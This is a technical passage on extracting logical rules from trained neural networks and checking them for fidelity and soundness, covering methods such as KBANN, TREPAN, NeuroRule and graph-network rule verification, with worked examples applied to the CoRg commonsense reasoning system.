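One true input gives −1 and two give 1, so the unit fires if at least two of the three inputs are true. Writing this with "and" alone takes three rules, one for a and b, one for a and c, and one for b and c. With more inputs, a single "at least" rule can replace many more of these, as "at least 5 of 10" replaces 252.

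Trained weights are never this neat, so the method first tidies them:

1. For each unit, group the inputs that have similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Drop any group that is too weak to change whether the unit fires.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, to make up for the changes.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold, and simplify it to an M-of-N rule where possible.

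Suppose a unit has weights of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1, with a bias of −3. The first three weights form a group and are each replaced by their average, 2. Their total, including the bias, is then always at least 1 away from zero. The fourth input can add only 0.1, so it can be ignored, and the rule is that the unit fires when at least two of the first three inputs are on. Grouping weights that differ widely can give a wrong rule. Weights of 4, 1 and 1 also average 2, but a unit with those weights and the same bias fires for the first input alone and doesn't fire for the other two together, so the two-of-three rule is wrong in both cases.

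The rules are also exact only if every unit is clearly on or off. A standard smooth unit outputs 0.73 for a total input of 1 and 0.27 for a total input of −1, so the next unit doesn't receive a clear "true" or "false". Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten brings these outputs very close to 1 and 0.

Towell and Shavlik reported that their rules came close to the accuracy of the network and were better than rules from earlier extraction methods. KBANN's extracted rules are easier to read because it builds its units from named rules, so they refer to things that a person has already named. In a network that starts from random weights, as CoRg's does, the same method would return rules about unnamed units, such as hidden unit 12.

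### Querying the network: TREPAN

Searching through weights is slow, so Craven and Shavlik proposed treating extraction as a learning problem in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*. The network labels examples, and an ordinary learning program looks for rules that fit the labels. The network can label as many new examples as the program needs, whereas a learning program usually has only a fixed set.

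TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, uses this idea to grow a decision tree:

1. Run the network on the training examples and keep its outputs as the labels, even where they are wrong.
2. Find the test that best separates the labels, and split the examples by it.
3. If few examples reach a branch, generate more inputs that would reach it and let the network label them.
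4. Expand next the branch where more tests could do the most to bring the tree into line with the network.
5. Stop when the tree reaches a size limit or the labels in every branch are almost uniform.

For step 4, TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network. If 20% of inputs reach a branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 30% of them, the branch scores 0.06. A branch with 5% reach and 50% disagreement scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands it later.

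An ordinary decision tree needs five tests to express the two-of-three unit. TREPAN can use an M-of-N condition as a single test, so it needs only one.

Craven (1996) pointed out that the method applies to any trained predictor, not only neural networks. It doesn't matter how many layers the network has or how they are connected. However, the tree is reliable only for the kinds of input that the queries covered, and it doesn't show how the network arrives at its outputs.

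### Going through a deep network layer by layer

DeepRED (2016) and ECLAIRE (2021) combine the two approaches. They use a tree or rule learner to relate one set of activations inside the network to another, without analysing the weights in between.

DeepRED starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations in every layer.
2. Learn a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. Its conditions have forms such as "unit 5 is above 0.6".
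3. For each of these conditions, learn a tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat until all the conditions are about the network's inputs.
5. Substitute the rules into one another, and remove those that are redundant or can never apply.

Substituting rules layer by layer can make the number of conditions grow exponentially. If expressing each condition takes six conditions in the layer below, one condition at the output becomes 216 after three layers. ECLAIRE avoids this growth by relating each hidden layer directly to the inputs. It learns rules that predict the network's output from a layer's activations, then learns when each of those rules applies in terms of the original inputs. Every substitution therefore takes one step, however deep the network is.

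Errors can also build up. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), a survey of hybrid systems, reports that extracting rules from the first layer of one kind of deep network was fast and effective, but extraction from higher layers lost accuracy. It also reports that interest in extraction faded until researchers began extracting rules only from particular layers or modules.

All these methods are now largely historical. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes tools that explain single decisions, such as SHAP and LIME, as the most prominent after-the-fact methods today. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one input. Other researchers look for circuits inside large networks, or train networks that people can read from the start. Of the older methods, querying a network to learn rules from its outputs has survived best, and *NeuroRule* is a recent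 example.

### The neural-symbolic cycle

CoRg's developers pointed to another route, which Shavlik (1992) described in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*. It has three stages: insert rules into a network, refine them by training, and extract the refined rules. Besold and colleagues expect extraction to help with maintenance and later learning as well as explanation.

*Learning Łukasiewicz Logic* (Harder and Besold, 2018) gives a simple way to do the insertion. Every link gets the same weight ω. A unit for "all l conditions are true" gets a threshold of (l − 0.5)ω, and a unit for "at least one is true" gets 0.5ω. With three conditions and a weight of 2, these thresholds are 5 and 1.

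If someone inserts the rule "all three must be true" and training lowers the threshold from 5 to 3, the threshold now matches that of the two-of-three unit above, so extraction returns "at least two of the three must be true". An expert can compare the two rules and judge whether the change makes sense.

*Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991) extracts both revised rules of this kind and rules for new features the network formed during training. The new features are harder to judge because they have no earlier version to be compared with.

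Harder and Besold completed the cycle for a logic with three values: true, false and unknown. One network contains a complete set of rules and generates training examples. A second network starts with some of those rules missing and has to learn them from the examples. The extraction program then looks for the smallest sets of inputs that make a unit fire and the largest sets that don't.

Harder and Besold allow no negative weights apart from the biases, so adding an input can never switch a unit off. If a and b together make the two-of-three unit fire, the program can skip the case where c is also true. This saves a lot of work, but n statements with three values each still have 3ⁿ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for 20 statements. Harder and Besold present the method as viable for small cases and say that extracting rules from networks tends to be intractable.

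CoRg's developers caution that the cycle assumes its input is already in logical form, which free-text questions are not. CoRg partly meets this requirement because KnEWS and Hyper produce logical facts, but the scorer's input is no longer in logical form. To use the cycle, CoRg would need a scorer that takes facts as input.

### Why CoRg's scorer resists extraction

A list of 100 words with 300 numbers each gives the scorer 30,000 numbers for the premise alone. An extraction method that used them directly might return a rule like this invented one:

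`if entry 212 of word 7 > 0.31 and entry 45 of word 12 ≤ −0.08, then the answer fits`

The rule might match the network perfectly and still explain nothing, because the entries have no names. Naming them probably wouldn't help, because "word 7" is a different word in every question. The representation is also what Ciatto and colleagues call distributed, which means that a single number is nearly meaningless without the numbers around it.

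The size of the network also makes its weights harder to read. CoRg's LSTM layers are recurrent, and Ciatto and colleagues have no separate category for recurrent networks in their classification of weight-reading methods. Kodavanti and colleagues list recurrent networks, conditions about language and explanations of embeddings as future work for NeuroRule. A method that only queries the scorer would run without trouble, but it would still need inputs that a person can read.

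### Rules over derived facts

The way round this is to give the rule learner different inputs from the scorer. The scorer still receives vectors, while the learner receives only a yes or no for each named fact, depending on whether its words are in the list. Nobody seems to have tried this with CoRg, but it would be simple enough:

1. List the facts in the premise's model, and group those that only occur together. In the frozen pond example, "cooling" comes from "freezing", so the two form a group.
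2. Switch the groups on and off, rebuild the word list each time, and score both answers.
3. Record which groups were present and which answer won.
4. Learn a short set of rules that predicts the winner from the groups.

The four-word example used for the deletion test has three groups, which makes eight possible lists. As before, the outcomes are invented.

| "winter" | "freezing" and "cooling" | "pond" | Answer chosen |
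|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | skating |
| no | yes | yes | skating |
| yes | no | yes | skating |
| no | no | yes | skating |
| yes | yes | no | boats |
| no | yes | no | boats |
| yes | no | no | skating |
| no | no | no | boats |

The rule "if 'pond' is present, choose skating, otherwise boats" matches seven of the eight outcomes. With a second rule, "if 'winter' is present and 'freezing' is not, choose skating", the set matches all eight. The second rule is hard to make sense of, so a developer may prefer the first rule alone, with its one known exception. The developer can trace each condition in the rules back to facts, and each fact back to its axioms and the sentence.

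Grouping the words also keeps the queries realistic. Without grouping, there would be 16 lists, and half of them would contain only one of "cooling" and "freezing". Hyper can't produce those lists, so rules about them would be useless.

These rules cover a single question. To learn rules about the scorer in general, one would pool many questions and use the facts from the premise and both answers. Few COPA questions are about ponds, so a rule about "pond" would rarely apply. More general facts such as "cooling" should recur more often, because Hyper can derive them from many words. The derived facts may be more useful to the rule learner than the words in the text, even though they had no visible effect on CoRg's accuracy.

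The rules should predict which answer wins rather than whether an answer fits. In the invented example, skating scored 0.62 and boats 0.58, so both "fit", and a rule that predicts only fit can't explain the choice between them. Predicting the margin between the two scores would keep more information, but most of the methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed handle only classes, not numbers.

Switching from vectors to named facts loses information. "Icy" and "freezing" probably have similar vectors, so the scorer is likely to treat them alike, but a rule about "freezing" doesn't cover "icy", so the learner would need a second rule. The rules also leave out word order, which can affect an LSTM, and they don't distinguish decisions where the top two scores were close from those where they were far apart.

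Readers may also infer too much from an extracted rule. If it mentions the fact "the pond froze", they may assume that the scorer received this fact, when it received only the separate words "pond" and "freezing". It's safer to write the rule using those words and list beside it the facts they came from.

Siebert and Stolzenburg considered replacing the scorer's input, a list of words, with a count for each word in a dictionary, since the order of facts in a logical model has no meaning. The inputs would then be readable because each would correspond to a particular word, and on a small network even Towell and Shavlik's method might work.

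But with counts alone, "dog" and "puppy" are unrelated inputs, and COPA's 500 training questions are far too few to learn about each word separately. Siebert and Stolzenburg were working on combining the counts with the word embedding, which would bring back the unnamed numbers. They also considered adding the structure of the proof as a matrix, which might have restored some of the links between facts that CoRg's preprocessing discards.

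### Networks that settle into formulas

Another approach avoids extraction after the fact by training the network so that its weights are themselves a formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with a logic in which truth values run from 0 to 1:

not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, these give the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". A simple unit can also compute them by adding its weighted inputs and its bias, then limiting the result to the range 0 to 1. Suppose p inputs have a weight of 1 and n have a weight of −1, which negates them. The unit computes "and" with a bias of 1 − p, and "or" with a bias of n. For three inputs, none of them negated, these biases are −2 and 0.

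A bias of −1 falls between the biases for "and" and "or". When its inputs are 0 or 1, that unit fires if at least two of its three inputs are true. This case is the easiest for KBANN but is difficult here. When a unit is neither a plain "and" nor "or", Leandro's procedure tries to split it into units with two inputs each and keeps the closest match.

One candidate formula for the two-of-three unit is "(a and b) or c", which is wrong for one of the eight possible inputs, the one where only c is true. Leandro measures the match as λ = exp(−mean error), which here is exp(−1/8), or about 0.88. The extracted formula is exact for some networks and approximate for others, and λ measures how closely it matches.

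Training has to push the weights to −1, 0 or 1, and Leandro compared three ways to do this. The first combines Levenberg–Marquardt, a training method that takes large, accurate steps on small problems, with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that adds them always has two weights of 1, so it can be read as "and" if its bias settles at −1 and as "or" if it settles at 0. The second rounds the weights every time the network runs, while training adjusts an unrounded copy. The third penalizes weights that are not whole numbers and weights that are not zero.

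The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs on six public datasets. The brackets show how many of the first method's runs ended with whole-number weights, as all runs of the other two methods did.

| Dataset | Inputs | Levenberg–Marquardt with residual connections | Rounding | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 111 | 66.8% (6) | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart disease | 22 | 57.0% (9) | 60.7% | 60.0% |
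| MONK-1 | 17 | 56.5% (7) | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| MONK-2 | 17 | 63.1% (7) | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 17 | 71.4% (10) | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 63.2% (0) | 57.2% | 63.2% |

These scores are poor. On heart disease, 37 of the 61 test patients were healthy, so a program that always answered "healthy" would also have scored 60.7%. On five of the six datasets, the version with penalties ended up giving the same answer every time.

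The best result was a single run on MONK-3, an artificial benchmark about robots, which reached 97.2% with this formula:

`not (body_shape or jacket_colour)`

Leandro regards this as the true rule and attributes the remaining errors to noise in the labels. But the rule behind MONK-3 is public, and it has two parts. A robot belongs to the class if its jacket isn't blue and its body isn't octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. If `body_shape` stands for an octagonal body and `jacket_colour` for a blue jacket, the formula covers only the first part. The only test cases it then gets wrong are the 12 octagonal robots with green jackets and swords, which gives an accuracy of 420 out of 432, or 97.2%. The formula describes the network exactly, so the network had learned only the first part of the rule.

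Leandro also shows a formula for heart disease that uses 5 of the 22 inputs and scored 85% in one run with penalties. However, Leandro reports an average of 60.0% for the same method, with no variation between runs. Because these figures conflict, it is better to treat the formula as an illustration than as a result.

Graded truth makes the formula harder to interpret. Part of it reads "not high blood pressure and not a depressed heart trace and not narrowed vessels". If these three conditions are true of a patient to degrees 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, their negations have values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Joining the negations with "and" gives 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 = 0, so the combined statement is completely false even though each part is more true than false. A doctor who reads "and" in its everyday sense would probably not expect that.

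### Evolving a rule set: NeuroRule

NeuroRule, like TREPAN, leaves the trained network unchanged and only queries it. TREPAN grows one tree, one test at a time, while NeuroRule starts with 100 rule sets and improves them over 200 generations. It scores each set by how often its output matches the network's, combines high-scoring sets, and makes random changes to conditions and rules. One version also favours sets with fewer conditions.

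A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then choose this class". If several rules apply, each adds a weight to its class, and the system chooses the class with the highest total. If none applies, the system uses a default rule. A reader therefore can't always judge a rule in isolation, because other rules may outweigh it even when it applies.

Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets, using a small network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. To test the rules on unfamiliar cases, they trained on data from the middle of the range and held back cases with extreme values. The table shows averages over ten runs in which the middle 90% of the data was available for training. The accuracies are for the short rule sets.

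| Dataset | Conditions, without and with the aim of brevity | Usual cases: network / rules | Extreme cases: network / rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 73.3 / 1.9 | 97.9% / 96.1% | 88.7% / 93.7% |
| Heart disease | 75.0 / 6.5 | 88.0% / 86.8% | 74.4% / 83.1% |
| Diabetes | 101.2 / 13.9 | 72.6% / 71.6% | 69.7% / 70.7% |

Across all the splits tested, the average number of conditions fell from 38.6–196.8 to 1.5–13.9. A person can take in fourteen conditions, but hardly 197. Accuracy was about the same as with the long rule sets, and in several cases better, so most of the extra conditions were evidently unnecessary.

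The results for extreme cases support replacing the network with the rules, but not using the rules to explain it. If the rules are right on 83.1% of the heart disease cases and the network on 74.4%, the two must disagree on at least 8.7% of them. In those cases, the rules explain a decision the network didn't make. Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy against the true labels but not how often the final rules agreed with the network.

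They also tried the method without the original data, using random inputs within the range of each feature. Accuracy on the usual cases was 88.3% for breast cancer and 83.3% for heart disease, compared with 93.8% and 87.6% for rule sets evolved on real data without aiming for brevity. They suggest that the rules had adapted to the network's behaviour in regions where it had hardly any training data. Random combinations of CoRg's words would probably cause the same problem, so the queries should stay close to lists that Hyper produces.

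For CoRg, NeuroRule's approach would be easier to try, because it needs only the scorer's choices and a yes or no for each group of facts. Leandro's approach would require replacing the scorer with a small network over named facts. The loss of accuracy would matter less than usual, since CoRg's scorer is not very accurate. The harder problem is that a formula learned from 500 questions and thousands of possible facts could easily fit all the questions by accident, and it would look just as clear as one that captured a real pattern.

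## Check the extracted rules against the network

A short, sensible rule such as "if 'pond' is present, choose skating" may still misdescribe the scorer, so it needs testing before anyone uses it to explain or predict a decision. The basic measure is fidelity, the share of test cases in which the rules give the same output as the network:

fidelity = cases where rules and network agree / all test cases

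Fidelity measures how closely the extracted rules match the network's outputs, whereas accuracy compares outputs with the correct answers. Extracting rules doesn't change the network's accuracy. As *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out, any disagreement between rules and network comes from the extraction, either because its conditions are too coarse or because the rule set is too small. Published fidelity figures need some care because, as Wurm (2025) notes in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, "fidelity" often means agreement with the training data, which is closer to accuracy.

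The rules' consistency between runs and their size also matter. Consistency is the share of cases in which two rule sets extracted from the same network with different random seeds give the same output. Size is best measured by counting conditions rather than rules, because a single rule can have thirty conditions.

No rule set is likely to do well on every measure. In the frozen pond example, one rule matched seven of the eight outcomes, and matching the eighth took a second rule that made little sense. "Always choose the first answer" is as short and consistent as a rule can be, but it would match CoRg's scorer only about half the time. If a network gives the same output in 95% of cases, a constant rule that always predicts that output would have a fidelity of 95%, so it is worth comparing any fidelity with that of the best constant rule.

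Rules that are more accurate than the network must disagree with it on some cases, as NeuroRule's rules did on the extreme heart disease cases, so high accuracy can count against them as an explanation of the network. Fidelity also affects consistency, because two rule sets that each match the network on 95% of cases can differ from each other on up to 10%.

### Fidelity on the network's mistakes

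Suppose a network chooses between two answers in 1,000 test cases and makes 60 errors. The extracted rules agree with it on 950 cases, but they reproduce only 20 of the errors. (The figures are invented.)

| | Network right | Network wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Rules disagree | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Fidelity | 98.9% | 33.3% | 95.0% |

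The extracted rules fail to reproduce two out of three of the network's wrong decisions. In those cases the rules give the right answer, so they can't explain why the network gave the wrong one.

Measuring the rules' accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. With only two possible answers, the rules are right whenever they disagree with a wrong network, so they are correct in 930 + 40 = 970 cases. Their accuracy is 97%, compared with the network's 94%, which looks like an improvement.

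This can easily happen when an extraction program maximises total agreement, because the errors make up only 6% of the cases and matching them adds little to the total. One remedy is to count each error several times during extraction, then measure fidelity on errors from a fresh test set. The test set should be large, because with only 60 errors, a measured fidelity of 33% is compatible with a true value from about 20% to 45%.

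This problem is smaller for CoRg because it would get about 237 of 500 unseen questions wrong. Rules with 95% fidelity would disagree with it on 25 of those 500 questions. Even if CoRg were wrong on all 25, the rules would still reproduce 89% of its mistakes.

### From a sample to a proof

If rules match a network on all of 1,000 randomly drawn cases, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of cases from the same source. This limit does not apply to other inputs. A hundred words that can each be present or absent make about 10³⁰ combinations, and a rule may disagree with the network on a great many of them without ever doing so in the sample.

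A proof has to cover every input. In Wurm's notation, a rule has a condition φ on the input and a conclusion ψ about the output, and it applies to a network N if:

for every input x: if φ(x), then ψ(N(x))

Wurm studies three yes-or-no problems:

- Do the given rules apply to the given network?
- Are the rules consistent, meaning that at least one network could obey them all? (This is a different matter from consistency between runs.)
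- Are the rules exhaustive, meaning that they leave at most one possible output for every input?

Deciding whether rules apply is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose units output 0 for a negative total and otherwise pass the total on unchanged. It is also co-NP-complete for Boolean networks whose units are either on or off and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. Both results cover simple if-then rules and the M-of-N rules that KBANN produces. Wurm shows that checking these rules for consistency or exhaustiveness is co-NP-hard for ReLU networks, so it is at least as difficult as deciding whether the rules apply.

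A single input on which an extracted rule fails is enough to prove the rule false, and anyone can check that input by running the network. But no known method can always quickly find such an input or establish that there is none, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Wurm's proof also shows why checking a rule against a network is hard. Once we know which ReLU units are on, and which side of each of the rule's boundaries the input falls on, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. But 20 units have about a million possible on-off patterns, and 100 units have about 10³⁰. Verification programs can rule out many patterns at once, which is how Marabou handled the digit networks with their 20 hidden units. CoRg's scorer is far larger, and Wurm's results don't cover its LSTM layers.

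Checking every list is still possible for a single CoRg question, as in the frozen pond example, which has eight. With 15 groups of facts, there are 32,768 lists, which take 65,536 runs of the network.

Wurm also proves that if a finite set of such rules is both consistent and exhaustive, a ReLU network that obeys it can only compute a constant. For example, the rule "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" fits both a network that always outputs 0 and a single ReLU unit. Adding "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" rules out the ReLU unit and leaves only the constant function.

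Rules of this kind can't fix the exact scores of skating and boats for every possible input. For any network whose output varies, there is a small region of inputs in which each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Rearranging the outputs inside that region gives a different network that obeys the same rules. This argument applies only to outputs that vary continuously, so rules could still determine which answer wins.

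### Sound rules from graph networks

Researchers in Oxford had already been verifying rules extracted from networks that complete knowledge graphs, though Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Ann supervises Bob", and usually lacks many true facts. A graph neural network predicts missing facts by giving each thing a list of numbers and updating that list using the lists of the things it is linked to.

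Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik objected in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022) that researchers often judged extracted rules by looking through them and claimed without justification that the rules "approximate" or "explain" a system. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* adds that the lack of guarantees matters most when people use the rules in safety-critical settings or to meet legal requirements.

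The guarantee they wanted is soundness. A rule r is sound for a network N if the network predicts every fact that the rule derives, whatever graph D they both start from:

T_r(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every D

Here T_r(D) is the set of facts that the rule derives, and T_N(D) is the set that the network predicts. A set of rules is complete if it derives everything the network predicts. Rules that are both sound and complete are equivalent to the network.

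A few small graphs are enough to check a rule if the network is monotonic, meaning that adding facts to a graph never removes a prediction. For the invented rule "if x is a professor and x supervises y, then x employs y", two graphs are needed. In the first, Ann is a professor who supervises Bob. In the second, Ann is a professor who supervises herself, which covers the case where x and y are the same. The rule is sound if the network predicts that Ann employs Bob in the first graph and that she employs herself in the second. Every other graph that meets the rule's conditions contains one of these two, possibly with different names, and its extra facts can't remove the prediction.

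Most trained networks are not monotonic, because they have negative weights. Suppose a network predicts a fact if its score is at least 1. The fact starts with a score of 5, but each extra neighbour of a certain kind lowers the score by 0.1. With 41 such neighbours the score is 0.9, so the network no longer predicts the fact, although the rule's conditions still hold. If extra facts can always push a fact's score below the threshold, no rule that concludes that fact can be sound.

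Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, found this problem in every network they trained in the ordinary way. They trained a version of R-GCN, a popular design, that adds up the neighbours' numbers, using ten random seeds on each dataset. They built some of the datasets by adding the consequences of known rules, so they knew what the network ought to learn. In one of these, most of the positive examples followed from simple rules of the form "if R links x to y, then so does S". R-GCN was 99.66% accurate on it without learning any sound rules. With negative weights forbidden, it was 99.67% accurate, and 98% of the known rules were sound for the network.

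Forbidding negative weights hurts performance when the data contains exceptions. Another dataset mixed simple rules with rules of the form "if R holds and S does not, then T holds". Morris and colleagues also tried a milder method, which sets small weights to zero during training until more than a chosen share of the network's outputs are certain to behave monotonically.

| Training | Accuracy | Known simple rules that are sound |
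|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R-GCN | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of outputs monotonic | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% monotonic | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% monotonic | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

Everyday knowledge has many exceptions. People take boats onto ponds unless the ponds are frozen, but a monotonic network that has concluded there are boats on a pond can't withdraw that conclusion when it is given the fact that the pond is frozen. Forcing a commonsense scorer to be monotonic would therefore probably make it less accurate.

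Soundness is also a strict standard. The graph that refutes a rule may need far more links than any real data would contain, and a rule that fails only on such graphs could still have high fidelity in use. Morris and colleagues list more relaxed definitions as future work. Still, the result shows that near-perfect accuracy is not enough to infer that a network follows the rules behind its data.

A sound rule, though correct about the network, can also be wrong about the world. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average the numbers of each node's neighbours and have no negative weights. On a dataset about universities, these networks had an accuracy of 91.5%, yet one of the sound rules was that everything is a publication. The networks had on average two such unconditional rules on that dataset and 29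 on another. These rules reveal a fault that the accuracy figure did not show.

Averaging also limits what a sound rule can express, since extra neighbours without the right properties dilute the average. Morris and Horrocks prove that if a rule such as "anyone who advises three graduate students is a professor" is sound for a network that averages, then so is the cruder rule "anyone who advises somebody is a professor". The result covers a broad class of rules without negation.

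A large number of sound rules may mean only that the network accepts nearly every fact. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, added a scoring function to monotonic networks. The function rates a possible link from the numbers that represent the two things it would join. Between 40% and 92% of the known rules were sound for these networks, depending on the dataset and the scoring function. For one version, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound because the network accepted nearly everything. It found every true fact in the test, but only 52% of the facts it predicted were true.

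For networks in which each node takes the largest of its neighbours' numbers instead of their sum, they also prove that a finite set of sound rules is equivalent to the whole network. In principle, one could find this set by testing every candidate rule, but on a dataset with 162,000 possible one-condition rules, testing the rules with two conditions was already impractical.

CoRg's scorer is not guaranteed to be monotonic. In the invented deletion test, removing "cooling" widened skating's lead, so adding it had narrowed the lead. A rule that holds for a short word list may therefore fail for a longer one. A quick way to look for counterexamples is to start with a list on which the rule holds and add words from other questions until the choice changes.

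### When the extraction has gone wrong

Extracted rules that change with the random seed are a warning sign, but the cause may be the network rather than the extraction. Leandro tested whether training could recover two known formulas. One method recovered the first formula exactly in one of ten trials and the second in five of ten. The version with penalties produced ten heart disease formulas, and the number of narrowed vessels was the only input that appeared in all of them. Each trial trained a new network, so the differences could come from the networks, the extraction, or both.

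One way to separate them is to repeat the extraction on the same network. If the rule sets use different conditions but give the same outputs, they probably describe the same behaviour in different words, as rules about "froze" and "freezing" might. Grouping such words should then help. If the outputs also differ, the extraction probably needs more queries.

Rules that change only when the network is retrained may still describe each network correctly. One of Morris and Horrocks' networks classified every research assistant as a graduate student, while the rule from another also required a publication. For CoRg, the rules should come from the ensemble of seven networks, because the ensemble makes the decision.

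Test cases that resemble those used for extraction won't reveal failures on unfamiliar inputs. CoRg's rules would need a test on questions from another source, such as the Story Cloze Test, with the fidelity reported separately. If fidelity is low, the network can label some of the new cases for another round of extraction, and the rest can be kept for testing. If that doesn't help, the rules should give no answer outside the range in which they passed. A default rule like NeuroRule's would still give an answer there, which would hide the rules' failure.

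The simplest way to avoid an unreadable rule set is to limit its size from the start. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* keeps its decision tree shallow, which also makes the tree less able to memorise rare combinations of conditions. A tree of depth four has at most 16 rules, with up to four conditions each. One can then raise the limit step by step until fidelity, especially on the network's errors, hardly improves.

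Short rules are worth trying before long ones when explaining a single decision. The general method of Morris and Horrocks gives a sound rule for any prediction, but these rules averaged 25 conditions on their university dataset. Searching for a simpler sound rule first reduced the average to 11. If no rule set short enough to read has acceptable fidelity, it is better to publish no general rules and explain individual decisions with deletion tests.

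## Check that the symbols mean what their names say

Every step in a trace can be logically correct and the trace can still mislead, because readers take the names of its symbols at face value. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, illustrate this with the sentence "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" and its translation:

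`Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A,B)`

A deduction engine treats this formula exactly like `P1(c1) ∧ P2(c2) ∧ R(c1,c2)`. Nothing in the formula makes `Cube` mean "is a cube" rather than "is a room". The link between symbol and meaning depends on whatever produced the symbol, which may be a parser, a language model or a trained network. If that link is wrong, the engine can't detect the error, and the trace looks the same as it would if the link were right.

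Two correct translations of a sentence can also differ in how much detail a trace can include. "Every student passed some exam" can be translated with a relation between students and exams, or with a single property, `PassedSomeExam`. A system that uses only the single property can't represent which exam a student passed. An explanation may therefore omit a detail that appears in the text because the system's vocabulary can't express it.

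### Errors in the parser

For the sentence "I then realized that I was not good at math", KnEWS produces a formula that includes these parts:

`person(A) ∧ person(B) ∧ realize(D) ∧ actor(D,B) ∧ topic(D,E)`

`¬∃F,G (good(G) ∧ theme(G,A) ∧ at(G,F) ∧ math(F))`

The formula turns the one "I" in the sentence into two people. B realizes something, A isn't good at math, and nothing identifies A with B. The topic E should be the fact about math, but the formula doesn't connect the two. Read literally, the formula means that somebody realized something and that somebody, possibly another person, isn't good at math.

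Schon and colleagues consider the formula sufficient for their purposes. That is reasonable for the scorer, since CoRg's preprocessing discards the links between facts anyway. But an explanation needs those links, and a program that turns `A` and `B` back into phrases would have to guess whether both refer to the narrator.

CoRg then changes the meaning twice when it handles negation. First, it applies the negation only to "good". The original formula is true if there is no math that A is good at, so it would hold even in a world without math. The new one is true only if there is some math that A is not good at. Second, it replaces "not good" with "bad", although a person of average ability is neither. Replacing "not dead" with "alive" would be harmless because there is nothing in between, but water that is not hot isn't necessarily cold.

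Sometimes a sentence negates one word but is mainly about something else. "They didn't release the UFO files until 2008" negates "release", but most readers will take it to mean that the files came out in 2008. If the program replaced "not release" with an opposite such as "withhold", the derived facts would no longer include the release.

### One vector for several senses

Even if KnEWS picks the right sense of a word, CoRg loses that choice when it looks up the word's vector, because the embedding has one vector per spelling. This is the same problem as with "trunk" in axiom selection. In the frozen pond example, CoRg's axioms equate ponds with pools, so "pool" would mean a small body of water, but its vector presumably also reflects swimming pools and billiards. "Skate" is also the name of a fish, which could explain some of its closeness to words about water.

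Suppose a word has two unrelated senses, whose separate vectors would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If texts use both senses equally often, the word's shared vector might lie halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). Its cosine similarity to each sense is then about 0.71, not far below the 0.84 that Schon reports for "dog" and "puppy". The word looks similar to the neighbours of both senses, whichever one the text uses.

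A quick check is to print each influential word with its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. If the neighbours of "skate" are mostly names of fish, its similarity to "pond" is not evidence that the decision involved ice.

### When a language model writes the formulas

Language models avoid some of the parser's clumsiness but make other mistakes. In *Quizzing the Translation*, Suo and Emami (2026) had GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both old by now, translate 150 sentences from the logic benchmark FOLIO into logical formulas. Human review confirmed errors in 29 of the 434 translations that a program could parse (about 7%). It also found errors in 16 of the 150 expert-written reference formulas (about 11%).

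*FOL-Proof* (2026) reports a much worse result on another test set. Of 3,000 translations by language models, 1,288 were malformed and only 692, or 23%, counted as correct against the reference. The two studies used different sentences and different standards of correctness, so neither figure predicts the error rate of another system. The malformed translations are less dangerous because a deduction engine will reject them. The other 1,020 incorrect translations were well-formed, so an engine could have built flawless traces on them.

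A serious error in a formula can lower its similarity score only slightly. Suo and Emami take the sentence "Holding companies hold several companies" and change one quantifier in its formula, so that every holding company holds every company. The altered formula still scores 0.94 out of 1 on Smatch++, which compares formulas as graphs.

Their own method tests what follows from a translation. For "Every car has a black, round wheel", a correct formula must imply that every car has a wheel and must not imply that everything has one. A theorem prover checks a list of such statements, and a translation scores higher the more of them it gets right. Correct translations averaged 0.80 and those with major errors 0.20. However, the method gave full marks to one translation that had turned "if" into "if and only if". It also needs a correct formula to generate the statements, but a person could write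 a few statements by hand for any important sentence.

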